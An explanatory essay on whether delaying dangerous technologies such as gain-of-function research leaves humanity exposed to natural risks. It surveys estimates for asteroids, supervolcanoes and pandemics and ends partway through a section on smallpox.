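# Does Delaying Dangerous Technology Leave Humanity Exposed to Natural Dangers? The Exposure Argument and the Case for Trial and Error

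## The two arguments and the distinctions they depend on

People who want to slow or stop a dangerous technology point to the harm it could do. A virus could escape from a laboratory, for example, or a new weapon could start a war that nobody wins. Two common replies accept this danger but still oppose delay. The first is that pandemics, asteroids and volcanic eruptions can also kill great numbers of people, and only further technology offers much protection against them. The second is that people learn to make things safe mostly by trying them and correcting mistakes, so halting development also halts the learning. Philosophers, economists and risk researchers have argued over both replies.

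Imagine a country whose virologists alter bird-flu viruses to find out which mutations would let them spread from person to person. The legislature fears an escape and bans the work. Thirty years later, a strain in wild birds acquires the same mutations naturally, crosses into people and kills tens of millions before anyone has a vaccine. The banned research would have helped scientists design that vaccine months earlier.

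Something close to the first half of this story happened in 2011, when two research groups, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, showed how easily a laboratory could make the H5N1 bird-flu virus more virulent and more transmissible. Supporters of these "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a virus abilities it lacked, said the work would keep vaccine makers ahead of natural mutation. According to the New Statesman (2021), many critics thought this theoretical benefit too small to justify the risk.

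### The exposure argument

The complaint against the imaginary ban has a general form, the exposure argument:

1. Nature poses dangers that could kill everyone or very many people.
2. Further technology would remove those dangers or greatly reduce them.
3. Delaying dangerous technology delays that protection.
4. The longer exposure does more harm than the delay prevents.

These premises imply that delaying dangerous technology is a mistake. Premise 3 depends on a link between the dangerous technology and the protective one. In the bird-flu case the two are closely linked, because the same experiment produces both the altered virus and the knowledge for the vaccine. Premise 4 compares two quantities, and someone could accept the other three premises but still reject the conclusion by disputing that comparison.

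The bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), used a version of the argument against the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu. They had warned that drugs or genetic changes that improve human thinking would speed up science and so give a malevolent few better means of mass destruction. Fenton replied that refusing the enhancement would not guarantee that we avoid destruction and could make it more likely. Her example is climate change, which enhanced scientists might solve in time. She assumes that climate change is human-caused, so her version covers more than the natural dangers in premise 1. Persson and Savulescu had already conceded that faster science would protect people better against asteroids and epidemics. They dispute premise 4 because they think such benefits count for little compared with the risk that humanity destroys itself.

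*Creators and Destroyers of Worlds*, a popular essay published in Quillette in May 2026, extends premise 1 to ordinary disease. It argues that if researchers abandoned the path to superintelligent AI, more than a billion people could die for lack of cures that would otherwise have been found. In a 2026 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also counts the people who will die of ageing and illness during a delay.

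### The trial-and-error argument

The second reply would apply even on a planet that no asteroid or plague ever threatened:

1. Nobody can fully know a technology's dangers before people use it.
2. People find and correct those dangers by trying the technology.
3. The ability to correct grows with knowledge and wealth.
4. Humanity can survive the errors it makes on the way.

On this view, continued development makes people safer, and stopping it leaves them as ignorant as they were when they stopped. In the imaginary country, laboratories went thirty years without the experiments, and so without the small leaks and near misses from which they would have learned better containment. If the legislature lifted the ban, the country's virologists would start again with the precautions of a generation earlier.

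The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and the physicist David Deutsch are the argument's best-known advocates. In *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (2015), Deutsch and the astronomer Martin Rees debated whether we can rely on knowledge to solve the problems that technology brings. Deutsch argued that all problems come from a lack of knowledge. Rees shared Deutsch's optimism about technology but was pessimistic about politics, and warned of catastrophic risks.

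The philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020), a book on the risk of human extinction, objects to premise 4. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch that humanity has done very well by trial and error because people can study what went wrong and because a visible disaster creates the will to change. But humanity would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe. Ord admitted that institutions that must never fail may also be dangerous, because they may restrict too much without anyone noticing what was lost.

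The idea that people learn by trying can also support going slowly. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats learning as a reason to limit how fast a technology grows in scale. Slow growth also gives people time to develop new laws, vaccines or safety research. The paper models this by letting a harmful technology become harmless at a rate that falls as its scale grows, on the assumption that harms are harder to mitigate once a technology is widespread.

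### Where the danger comes from, and how much it destroys

A *natural risk* is a danger that would exist without human activity, such as an asteroid impact or a very large eruption. A *human-made risk* is a danger that human activity creates, such as nuclear war or an engineered pathogen. Ord told Fitch that natural risks have been with humanity for all of its two hundred thousand years, and that the risks people pose to themselves rose above that background only with the atomic bomb. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Bird flu, for example, evolves in wild birds, but poultry farms and air travel help it spread.

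An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The imaginary country's loss of tens of millions of people was not one, because the country carried on. Bostrom's *Existential risks* (2002) gives the standard definition, an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He excluded a world war with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from both. Ord's examples of existential catastrophe without extinction are a collapse that ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever, and an inescapable totalitarian regime that rules the whole world.

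The difference between killing very many people and killing everyone matters to both arguments. The exposure argument's phrase "everyone or very many people" combines two claims with quite different evidence. The Black Death may have killed a third of Europe's population, but no disease has ever ended the human species. In the trial-and-error argument, the difference determines which errors count as survivable. A laboratory leak that killed a thousand people would be terrible, but the survivors could still learn from it how to improve air filters.

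### Hazard rates, and two ways of running a risk

The *hazard rate* is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Take a rate of one in a thousand per year, a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic. The chance of surviving one year is then 99.9%, of surviving a century about 90%, and of surviving a thousand years about 37%. *Cumulative risk* is the hazard rate added up over time: 0.1 after the century, 1 after the thousand years. If H(T) stands for cumulative risk up to time T, the probability of surviving throughout is

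S(T) = e^(−H(T)).

Cumulative risk in this sense is a sum of rates and can exceed 1. The survival probability only gets closer and closer to zero.

Hazard rates can also change. If the rate of one in a thousand fell by 1% every year, cumulative risk would never exceed about 0.1, and the chance of surviving forever would be about 90%. In a model from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the hazard rate instead rises with the logarithm of consumption if transformative AI runs the economy and nobody works to reduce existential risk. If consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rate then rises by the same amount each year.

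A *state risk* accumulates for as long as one stays in a given condition. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses asteroids as an example. Unless someone learns to deflect them, the risk that one of a certain size hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the risk by 2029. A *transition risk* comes from moving to a new condition, however long one waited before. Bostrom drew the distinction in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls the second kind "step risk" and compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. A better map helps, and waiting is useful only if someone draws one in the meantime. The forum entry's clearest example of a transition risk is the creation of advanced AI.

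Natural risks are typically state risks, but so are some human-made ones. The danger of nuclear war, for example, accumulates for as long as rival powers keep the weapons. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) therefore divides risks into three groups: natural state risks, human-made state risks and human-made transition risks. He considers an AI far more capable than people, which might destroy humanity on arrival or, if it went well, protect humanity from nearly everything else. Delaying this AI gives researchers more time to make its arrival safe, but it also prolongs exposure to asteroids and nuclear war, and lets other dangerous technologies arrive before the AI can help manage them.

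These terms allow an exact statement of premise 4 of the exposure argument, at least where existential catastrophe is concerned. Suppose that people face a constant hazard rate h until they adopt a new technology, that adopting it after a delay of D years carries a transition risk p(D), and that success removes the old hazard entirely. The chance of coming through is

e^(−hD) × (1 − p(D)).

The first factor shrinks with every year of delay, while the second grows if people use the time to prepare. With h at one in a thousand per year and a transition risk of 5% today, the chance of coming through safely without delay is 95%. A ten-year delay that cuts the transition risk to 3% raises that chance to about 96%. If the delay cuts the risk only to 4.5%, the chance falls to about 94.5%. McAleese gives the same test in words, favoring speed if another year of waiting adds more risk from everything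 else than a year of safety research removes from the technology itself.

The formula gives no weight to a plague that kills a tenth of humanity or to people who die of ordinary illness while they wait, and it assumes that the technology removes every other danger once it works. People also disagree about the inputs. In 2014 Bostrom judged the state risk of waiting to be low compared with the transition risk of advanced AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for a reading group on his book. The notes also report an objection from Kenzi Amodei, who starts from the fact that we see no alien civilisations among some 10²² stars. Somewhere between a lifeless star and a civilisation that spreads through space, there must be a step that almost nobody passes, called the "Great Filter". An AI that wiped out its makers and then spread through space would also be visible, so it is a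 poor candidate for the filter. She argued that if the filter still lies ahead of us, the dangers that come before such an AI, including ones nobody has thought of, deserve more weight than Bostrom gave them.

### Four proposals under one name

"Stopping" a technology can mean at least four things, and an argument against one may not apply to the others. A *delay* stops development temporarily, while a *permanent halt* ends it for good. Either can apply to one technology or to all technologies.

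| | One technology | All technology |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The legislature suspends bird-flu experiments for ten years | Every field stops for ten years, then resumes |
| Permanent halt | Nobody ever runs the experiments again | Humanity keeps today's tools for good |

A ten-year suspension of the bird-flu experiments prolongs exposure to one danger, and only to the extent that the experiments would have reduced it. Vaccine production, disease surveillance and the rest of virology continue. So does research on containment, and the experiments may be safer when they resume. If the plague arrives during those ten years, the country will still lack any protection the experiments would have provided by then. The probability that it arrives in that period depends on the hazard rate.

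A permanent ban on the same experiments closes that route to a vaccine for good, so how much is lost depends on whether the same protection can be achieved another way. The virologists also never learn from running the experiments, though they may learn much from related work.

Delaying all technology for ten years would stop dangerous experiments, but it would also stop work on the filters, vaccines and telescopes that would make people safer. Transition risks would fall during such a pause only if something other than technology improved, such as treaties or the habits of governments. According to the trial-and-error argument, more would also be lost than if only some fields were delayed, because people could not make up for the missed lessons by learning from other fields.

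If all technological development stopped permanently, any state risk that present tools cannot remove would keep accumulating. *What is existential security*, a commentary on Ord's book, explains that even a very low yearly risk, if it stays constant, makes an existential catastrophe practically certain eventually. The risk need not come from nature. The economist Philip Trammell and his co-author Leopold Aschenbrenner apply similar reasoning to dangers that people have already created.

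## How likely nature is to end humanity, and which of its dangers technology can remove

Judging premise 4 of the exposure argument requires knowing how fast natural risk builds up during a delay. Adding up estimates for each hazard could miss some hazards, and others are hard to estimate because nobody has seen, for example, what a 5 km asteroid would do to a modern population. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) avoids both problems by starting from how long humans have already survived.

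### What 200,000 years of survival can show

Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, which the paper rounds to 200,000. Suppose that in each of those years nature had the same small chance p of killing everyone. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving all of them is

(1 − p)^200,000.

For small p, this is almost exactly e^(−200,000p), the earlier survival formula with a constant hazard rate. If p is 1 in 1,000 per year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about one in 10^87. At 1 in 14,000 it is about one in a million, and at 1 in 87,000 about one in ten. At 1 in 100 million, survival is almost certain.

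These figures are likelihoods, meaning the chance of the record we have if the risk were p, not the chance that the risk is p. "One in ten" therefore doesn't mean that there is a 10% chance of a risk above 1 in 87,000. But if a rate would make our survival a one-in-a-million event, it would take very strong independent evidence to believe in that rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat 1 in 14,000 as a nearly certain ceiling on the yearly risk, and 1 in 87,000 as a ceiling that deserves modest confidence. They do not offer either as a best estimate. The record fits a yearly risk of one in a billion just as well.

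One attraction of the method is that it covers every natural hazard at once, including any that nobody has thought of. It also works if the risk varied over time, in which case the ceilings apply to the average. And a longer record gives a lower ceiling:

| Record starts with | Years survived | Ceiling, modest confidence | Ceiling, near certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopian fossils) | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
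| Modern humans (older Moroccan fossil) | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The last row counts the survival of the whole genus *Homo*, which includes Neanderthals and *Homo erectus*, as our own. This assumes that our species is in no more danger than the genus was, which is questionable because a genus can outlive most of its species. *Homo habilis* died out after about 700,000 years, but the last row doesn't count that extinction because other human species survived. The median hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives) lasted about 970,000 years, after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. That lifespan is only just compatible with a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000, so the genus figure is much less cautious than the one from Ethiopian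 fossils.

### The objection that survivors always observe survival

If humans had died out 150,000 years ago, nobody would be alive to study the fossil record. Anyone who looks back at their own species' history will find that it survived, however dangerous the world was. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, and it might make humanity's long survival worthless as evidence that the natural risk of extinction is low.

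Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the selection effect could distort their ceilings. They added a second event to the model, the moment when a species becomes able to study its own past, and counted only the histories in which that moment comes before extinction. Suppose a species like ours typically lasts 1,000 years, while science takes a million years on average to appear but could appear at any time. Nearly all such species die out before they have any science. The few that develop it do so early, so their scientists find a record of only about 1,000 years. Scientists who find a record of 200,000 years therefore have good reason to think they don't live in such a dangerous world. In this version of the model, the selection effect always changes the ceilings by less than a factor of two. At worst, the 1 in 87,000 ceiling rises to about 1 in 53,000.

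The reply depends on science having some chance of coming early. If every species needed exactly 200,000 years to develop science, all scientists would find a record at least that long, and its length would be no evidence about the danger. A model in which science requires many separate steps comes close to this. At a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 14,000, the model needs about 16 steps to make a 200,000-year record expected, and the chance of completing them within 10,000 years is then less than one in a trillion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think nobody could be so sure that science must come late. They cite evidence that the timing can vary: artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

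Art is only indirect evidence about science, though. Without farming there would probably have been no cities or universities, and farming began independently on several continents within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. Perhaps the climate had made farming impractical everywhere until then. If so, early science was much less likely than the art suggests.

Evidence that doesn't depend on human survival is more reassuring, because it gives rates well below the ceilings from the 200,000-year record. Before humans interfered, mammals went extinct at an estimated rate of up to 1.8 per million species per year, or about 1 in 560,000 per year for a given species. Even on a generous count, there have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

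### Whether the past rate still applies

The ceilings hold only for risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Some must have fallen, since eight billion people spread across six continents are harder to wipe out than a small population of foragers in Africa. But others may have risen. A government could now mistake an asteroid's explosion for a nuclear attack and retaliate, and modern travel can spread a disease that would once have died out locally.

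Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that the record remains informative even then. If natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the genus ceiling is right. More than nine-tenths of the risk would then come from modern conditions, so it would be strange to call it natural.

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, has objected that the calculation ignores how natural hazards might interact with the fragility of modern civilization. Foragers did not depend on power grids or container ports. His objection seems stronger against using the record to estimate death tolls than against using it to estimate the risk of extinction. A few years without harvests could kill billions of people who depend on farming and trade, but extinction would also require the death of everyone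 who could fish, forage or live off stored food.

### Ord's estimates, hazard by hazard

In *The Precipice*, Ord did make the list that the 2019 paper avoids. He estimated the chance that each hazard causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and warned that any of the figures could easily be three times too high or too low:

| Natural hazard | Chance of existential catastrophe in 100 years |
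|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |

The yearly ceilings of 1 in 14,000, 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 870,000 become about 1 in 140, 1 in 870 and 1 in 8,700 over a century. Ord's total is just below the strictest ceiling, but the two figures are not independent, because Ord co-authored the 2019 paper. They also measure slightly different risks, since the paper covers extinction and Ord covers existential catastrophe, which can leave survivors. He lists naturally arising pandemics separately because human society affects them so much.

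Ord put the total for human-made risks at 1 in 6, more than 1,600 times the natural total. His estimate relies heavily on judgement, but human-made risk would exceed natural risk even if the true figure were much lower. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to human extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious upper limit on annual natural risk. At that limit, ten years of delay would add about 0.07 percentage points to the chance of natural extinction.

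### Finding asteroids

Small asteroids hit Earth much more often than large ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates of one impact every 500,000 years by a body at least 1 km wide, and one every 6 million years by a body at least 5 km wide. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago was about 10 km wide.

The death toll from an impact is much less certain than how often impacts happen. In 1994 the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison judged that a 2 km body would disrupt ecosystems worldwide and kill a large fraction of humanity. Dust would do most of the damage, by blocking sunlight and ruining harvests far from the crater. Other researchers think that a 1 km body would not cause a global catastrophe. Impacts that raise enough dust and sulphur to severely disrupt photosynthesis seem to happen only about once in 15 million years.

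Technology has already removed most of the risk from large asteroids, mainly by finding them. Once astronomers have measured an asteroid's orbit, they can usually calculate whether it will hit the Earth in the coming century. In the 1990s NASA took on the goal of discovering at least 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km. According to Ord, astronomers had found about 95% of those between 1 and 10 km wide, and probably all the larger ones. The chance that an asteroid 1 to 10 km wide will hit the Earth in an average century is about 1 in 6,000. Since only the undiscovered 5% could still hit unexpectedly, Ord put the chance for the next century at 1 in 120,000. Comets from the outer solar system remain a harder problem, because they may give only months or a few years of warning.

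The search is much less complete for smaller asteroids. The Independent's *Nasa’s new telescope to help defend Earth from ‘city-killer’ asteroids* (2026) reports that astronomers have found fewer than half of those wider than about 140 metres. NASA is building an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find 90% of them within a decade. It will also search near the direction of the Sun, where telescopes on the ground have trouble looking. As of May 2026, NASA planned to launch it no earlier than September 2027 (NASA, 2026). The contractor delivered the telescope's sunshade that month, which NASA's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026) describes as ahead of schedule.

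Measurement alone can rule out a feared impact, as it did with the asteroid 2024 YR4. Astronomers spotted the 60-metre asteroid in December 2024. According to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026), they at one point gave it a 1 in 32 chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032, with enough force to devastate a city. The early observations fitted a wide band of possible paths, and the Earth lay across about 3% of it. More observations narrowed the band, and by February 2025 the Earth was outside it. The Moon was still inside, with about a 4% chance of being hit.

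The asteroid then became too faint for ground-based telescopes. In February 2026 astronomers found it again with the James Webb Space Telescope, and their two sets of observations reduced the uncertainty about its encounter with the Moon more than thirtyfold. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* predicts that it will pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km.

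Engineers built the Webb telescope to look at distant galaxies and ancient black holes. This supports the exposure argument in one respect, because technology developed for other purposes sometimes provides protection, and stopping all technology would prevent that. However, a ban on the bird-flu experiments would not have delayed Webb.

### Moving asteroids

If astronomers find an asteroid on a collision course, someone has to move it or evacuate the people beneath it. NASA tested moving an asteroid on 26 September 2022, when it flew its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos at more than 22,000 km per hour. Dimorphos is 151 metres wide and orbits a larger asteroid called Didymos. Each orbit took 11 hours and 55 minutes before the collision, which cut this by 33 minutes, or nearly 5%. This was much more than the scientists had predicted.

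Telescopes on Earth could measure the new orbit but could not show what had happened to the asteroid. The European Space Agency sent a second spacecraft, Hera, to find out, and its team presented the first findings in November 2026. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) reports that DART flattened one face of Dimorphos into a crater as wide as the asteroid and left it tumbling. Hundreds of boulders, each a few metres across, now circle the pair. Researchers still have to determine the mass of Dimorphos. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) explains that the mass will help them work out how much momentum the collision transferred, and so how other asteroids might respond to a similar impact.

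So the method works on at least one asteroid, Dimorphos, but Dimorphos is far too small to threaten humanity. A 1 km asteroid of the same density would have about 290 times its mass, and a 10 km one about 290,000 times.

Warning time also matters a great deal. A push that changes an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second shifts it by about 3,000 km in ten years, not counting orbital effects, which usually make the shift larger. The same push a month before impact shifts it by only 26 km, and the Earth is nearly 13,000 km across. For a very large asteroid, or one discovered late, the best available tool would probably be a nuclear explosive, which nobody has tested on an asteroid. Premise 3 of the exposure argument has some force here, because the protective technology is also the dangerous one.

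### The deflection dilemma

The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (1994) that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Large natural impacts are so rare that even a small chance of misuse could outweigh the protection. Sagan and Ostro therefore argued against building a deflection system before anyone needed it, though they supported the search for asteroids.

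Ord puts the chance of an impact by a body 1 to 10 km across at 1 in 120,000 per century, or about 1 in 12 million per year. If a deflection system removed this risk completely but created a chance of more than 1 in 12 million per year that someone would cause an equally large impact, by malice or by accident, people would be in more danger with the system than without it. The survey of large asteroids has made the dilemma worse, because it has left so little natural risk for a deflection system to remove.

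Misusing asteroid deflection would be difficult, however. An attacker would need an asteroid that already passed fairly close to the Earth, and might have to wait years for it to arrive while astronomers elsewhere watched it change course. A state that wanted to destroy an enemy could use nuclear missiles, which are faster and much easier to aim. Ord notes that several deflection methods are strong enough to knock an asteroid off a collision course but too crude to steer it at a particular country. DART, for example, gave its asteroid a much larger push than predicted, which is fine for making an asteroid miss the Earth but not for hitting a target. Poor aim would matter less to someone who wanted to kill everyone and didn't care where the asteroid landed. Ord considers a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely, but thinks it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one.

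The dilemma is least troubling when astronomers search for dangerous asteroids before anyone builds a deflector. If they find an asteroid decades before it would hit, engineers can build a deflector for it then, and nobody has to keep one ready in the meantime. There might not be time to build one for a comet found only a year before impact.

### Large volcanic eruptions

A very large eruption could kill most of its victims through hunger. Sulphur gas from the volcano forms droplets high in the atmosphere that reflect sunlight for several years, so crops fail on other continents. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, the largest in recorded history, brought a cold summer and failed harvests to Europe and North America the following year. The eruptions that worry risk researchers eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, several times as much as Tambora did. None has occurred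 in recorded history, so any estimate of the death toll has to come from models of climate, farming and trade.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list a 2004 estimate that these eruptions happen once every 1.1 million years and a 2018 estimate of once every 17,000 years, about 65 times as often. They describe the newer rate as higher than their most cautious ceiling on the extinction rate, 1 in 14,000 per year, although 1 in 17,000 is slightly lower than that. The newer rate is well above their ceiling of 1 in 87,000.

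If such eruptions happen every 17,000 years, humans have lived through about a dozen of them. A typical one must therefore be survivable for the species, even for people with stone tools. The newer estimate makes a worldwide famine more likely in any given century, with the chance of an eruption at about 1 in 170, but makes it less plausible that any one eruption would kill everyone. Combined with Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 for the century, it implies that roughly one such eruption in sixty would permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

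The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, is the best test of what humans can survive. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a blog post that compiles historical disasters, lists a 97% fall in the human population around that time, possibly caused by the eruption. The link to the eruption is controversial, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give reasons to doubt it. Some climate records from Africa show no severe volcanic winter, although they average over decades and could miss a short one. Communities in South Africa thrived both before and after the eruption. Most other great apes also avoided a population collapse, though eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans may not have.

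Estimates of how often an eruption the size of Toba occurs range from once in 60,000 years to once in 6 million. Flood basalts, outpourings of lava that can continue for hundreds of thousands of years, are much bigger. Geologists have linked several to mass extinctions, but flood basalts occur only about once every 20 to 30 million years.

Technology can do less about eruptions than about asteroids. Volcanologists can often see an eruption coming. Their warnings at Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991 led the authorities to evacuate tens of thousands of people before it erupted. Evacuation saves people near the volcano but does not protect harvests elsewhere. Engineers have proposed cooling the magma beneath a dangerous volcano by pumping water through the hot rock around it. Nobody has tested this or any other way of preventing a very large eruption, and a test might be risky.

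The alternative is to prepare for the famine. World cereal stocks amount to roughly four months of consumption, far too little to replace several bad harvests in a row. *Resilience to global food supply catastrophes* (Baum et al., 2015) compares three ways of feeding people after such a disaster and favours some mixture of all three. Stored food works in almost any emergency but is expensive. Ordinary farming is efficient but may fail if the sky is dark enough. Food produced without sunlight, for example from wood or fossil fuels, costs little to prepare for, but producers would have to expand quickly after the disaster, and people might not want to eat it.

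Grain stores are an ancient technology, and growing food from wood or gas does not require anything that could end civilization, so delaying a particular dangerous technology would usually do little to weaken protection against eruptions. An exception would be a technology powerful enough to speed up everything else, such as the advanced AI in McAleese's comparison. Dangerous stellar explosions happen near the Earth perhaps once in 100 million years, and nobody has a defence against them or is likely to have one soon.

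### Catastrophes that most people survive

The upper limits on extinction risk don't apply to disasters that kill 1% or 10% of humanity, which have been far more common. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* combines Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divides each death toll by the world population at the time. It counts 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. A stricter group includes only those that killed at least 1% in less than a decade.

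| Type of event | Killed at least 0.1% | Killed at least 1% within a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Wars | 33 | 5 |
| Famines | 28 | 8 |
| Epidemics | 15 | 4 |
| Forced labour | 6 | 0 |
| Natural disasters | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 85 | 17 |

Eleven of the 17 events in the stricter count happened after 1500, a rate of about 2% per year. Frequency falls roughly in proportion to severity, so an event that kills 10% of humanity is about a tenth as common as one that kills 1%. Its rate is therefore about 0.2% per year, or once in 500 years. That is still about 170 times the upper bound of 1 in 87,000 per year for natural extinction.

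For natural causes at least, the same pattern cannot extend all the way to extinction. If it did, an event that killed everyone would have a yearly chance of about 1 in 5,000, and humans should have died out some 40 times in the past 200,000 years. The frequency must fall much more steeply somewhere above a death toll of 10%. One likely reason is that many hazards weaken as they kill. An epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect, and a famine eases when fewer people share the remaining food.

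The historical rates are rough estimates. The number of recorded catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better technology should have made rarer. This is most likely because historians have better records of recent centuries, so the real rate in earlier times was probably higher than the recorded one. But catastrophes have been much rarer since about 1960. The larger group includes nine famines from the first half of the twentieth century and only one from the second half, the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961.

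Of the 17 worst events, 4 were natural if one counts only the epidemics, and 12 if one also counts every famine. The epidemics started with natural microbes, although people helped to spread them, and according to the post, famine had already weakened Europeans before the Black Death arrived. The eight famines are harder to classify because drought or cold often combined with war or bad government. The other five events were wars, so none of the 17 was an asteroid impact, an eruption or an earthquake.

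Better farming and storage have probably made famines permanently rarer. The frequency of epidemics has changed less. The larger group includes two epidemics from the first half of the twentieth century, one from the second half, and COVID-19.

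## Pandemics as the hardest case

Unlike asteroids and eruptions, epidemics have repeatedly killed large shares of humanity. Technology also has a better record against disease than against any other natural danger. The exposure argument is therefore strongest against delaying risky biological research.

### The Black Death and the influenza of 1918

Plague reached Sicily by ship in 1347 and crossed most of Europe within four years. Historians' estimates of the death toll range from about 25% to about 60% of Europe's population. Europe had perhaps 80 million of the world's 400 million people, so European deaths alone made up between 5% and 12% of humanity. Nobody has good figures for the Middle East or Asia.

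The range is wide because medieval governments did not count their populations. Historians rely on tax rolls, manor records and lists of newly appointed priests, which cover some districts far better than others. In 2022 Adam Izdebski and colleagues studied pollen from lakes and wetlands, which shows whether farmers kept working their fields or abandoned them. Farming shrank sharply in central Italy, for example, but continued or grew in much of Spain and east-central Europe. If they are right, anyone who applies death rates from the hardest-hit regions to the whole continent will overestimate the total.

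About a third of the world's population fell ill in the 1918 influenza pandemic, according to *The influenza of 1918* (Humphreys, 2018). Estimates of the death toll rose for most of a century. *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza* lists estimates of 21.5 million from the 1920s, 24.7 to 39.3 million from 1991, and about 50 million from 2002, with an upper limit of 100 million. A 2018 estimate was lower, at about 17 million. The world population was roughly 1.8 billion, so by these estimates the virus killed between 1% and 5.5% of humanity. Many countries registered deaths poorly or not at all, and much of the difference comes from how researchers fill those gaps.

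The death rate also varied widely from place to place. In Montevideo the pandemic killed about 0.27% of the population over two years, according to *The 1918 influenza pandemic in Montevideo*, compared with 4% to 5.8% in Kenya and up to 8% in one Indian province. Differences in researchers' methods are unlikely to account for a gap this large. Nobody had a flu vaccine, or antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed, so people's health and living conditions must have mattered a great deal.

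### How often extreme epidemics occur

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, estimated how often to expect something as bad as 1918. They collected records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, including 182 with a known duration and death toll. They stopped at 1945 because they wanted to know how epidemics behave when no vaccine or effective drug ends them. For each epidemic they calculated an intensity:

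i = deaths ÷ (duration in years × world population at the start).

The 1918 pandemic, for which they used a figure of 32 million deaths, had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year.

They then considered separately how intense an epidemic is likely to be once it has started and how many epidemics occur each year. They assumed that the distribution of intensity has stayed the same since 1600, because epidemics of very different diseases all fit a single curve. For all but the mildest epidemics, the chance of exceeding intensity i falls in proportion to i^(−0.71), so an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. The historical count of all catastrophes, which measured severity by total deaths, suggested a steeper fall, with catastrophes ten times as severe being about ten times as rare.

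The yearly number of epidemics varied ninefold over the period. Epidemics were more than four times as frequent around 1918 as between 2000 and 2019. As a result, an epidemic at least as intense as that of 1918 was a once-in-91-years event then but is a once-in-400-years event now (95% confidence interval 332 to 489 years). Covid-19 killed about 0.33 people per thousand per year, which is a once-in-59-years event on the curve, but lockdowns and quarantine reduced the number of deaths. If Covid-19 would otherwise have killed eight times as many people, as one model found for some countries, it was a once-in-209-years event. At that rate, someone who lives for a hundred years would have a 38% chance of experiencing another like it.

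The confidence intervals understate the uncertainty in these estimates because they allow for errors of up to 50% in the recorded intensities but not for the possibility that the curve is wrong. The curve implies that about 1 epidemic in 285 reaches the intensity of 1918, so 395 epidemics should include one or two such events. The data contain one, so the estimate of how rare such epidemics are depends heavily on that one event. Marani and colleagues also left out ongoing epidemics, including HIV, which has killed tens of millions of people. Their estimate for today combines the recent number of outbreaks with the intensity of epidemics before modern medicine, so it describes a disease that doctors could not treat.

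### Smallpox, from inoculation to eradication

Smallpox usually killed about 30% of the people who caught it, and it killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. People in parts of Asia and Africa found the first protection long before anyone knew what a virus was. They scratched matter from a patient's sores into the skin of a healthy person, who usually had a mild case and was then immune. Cotton Mather, a minister in Boston, learned of the method from Onesimus, a man he enslaved, and during the epidemic of 1721 he persuaded the doctor Zabdiel Boylston to try it. Six of Boylston's roughly 240 patients died, or 2.5%, compared with about 14% of the Bostonians who caught smallpox in the ordinary way.

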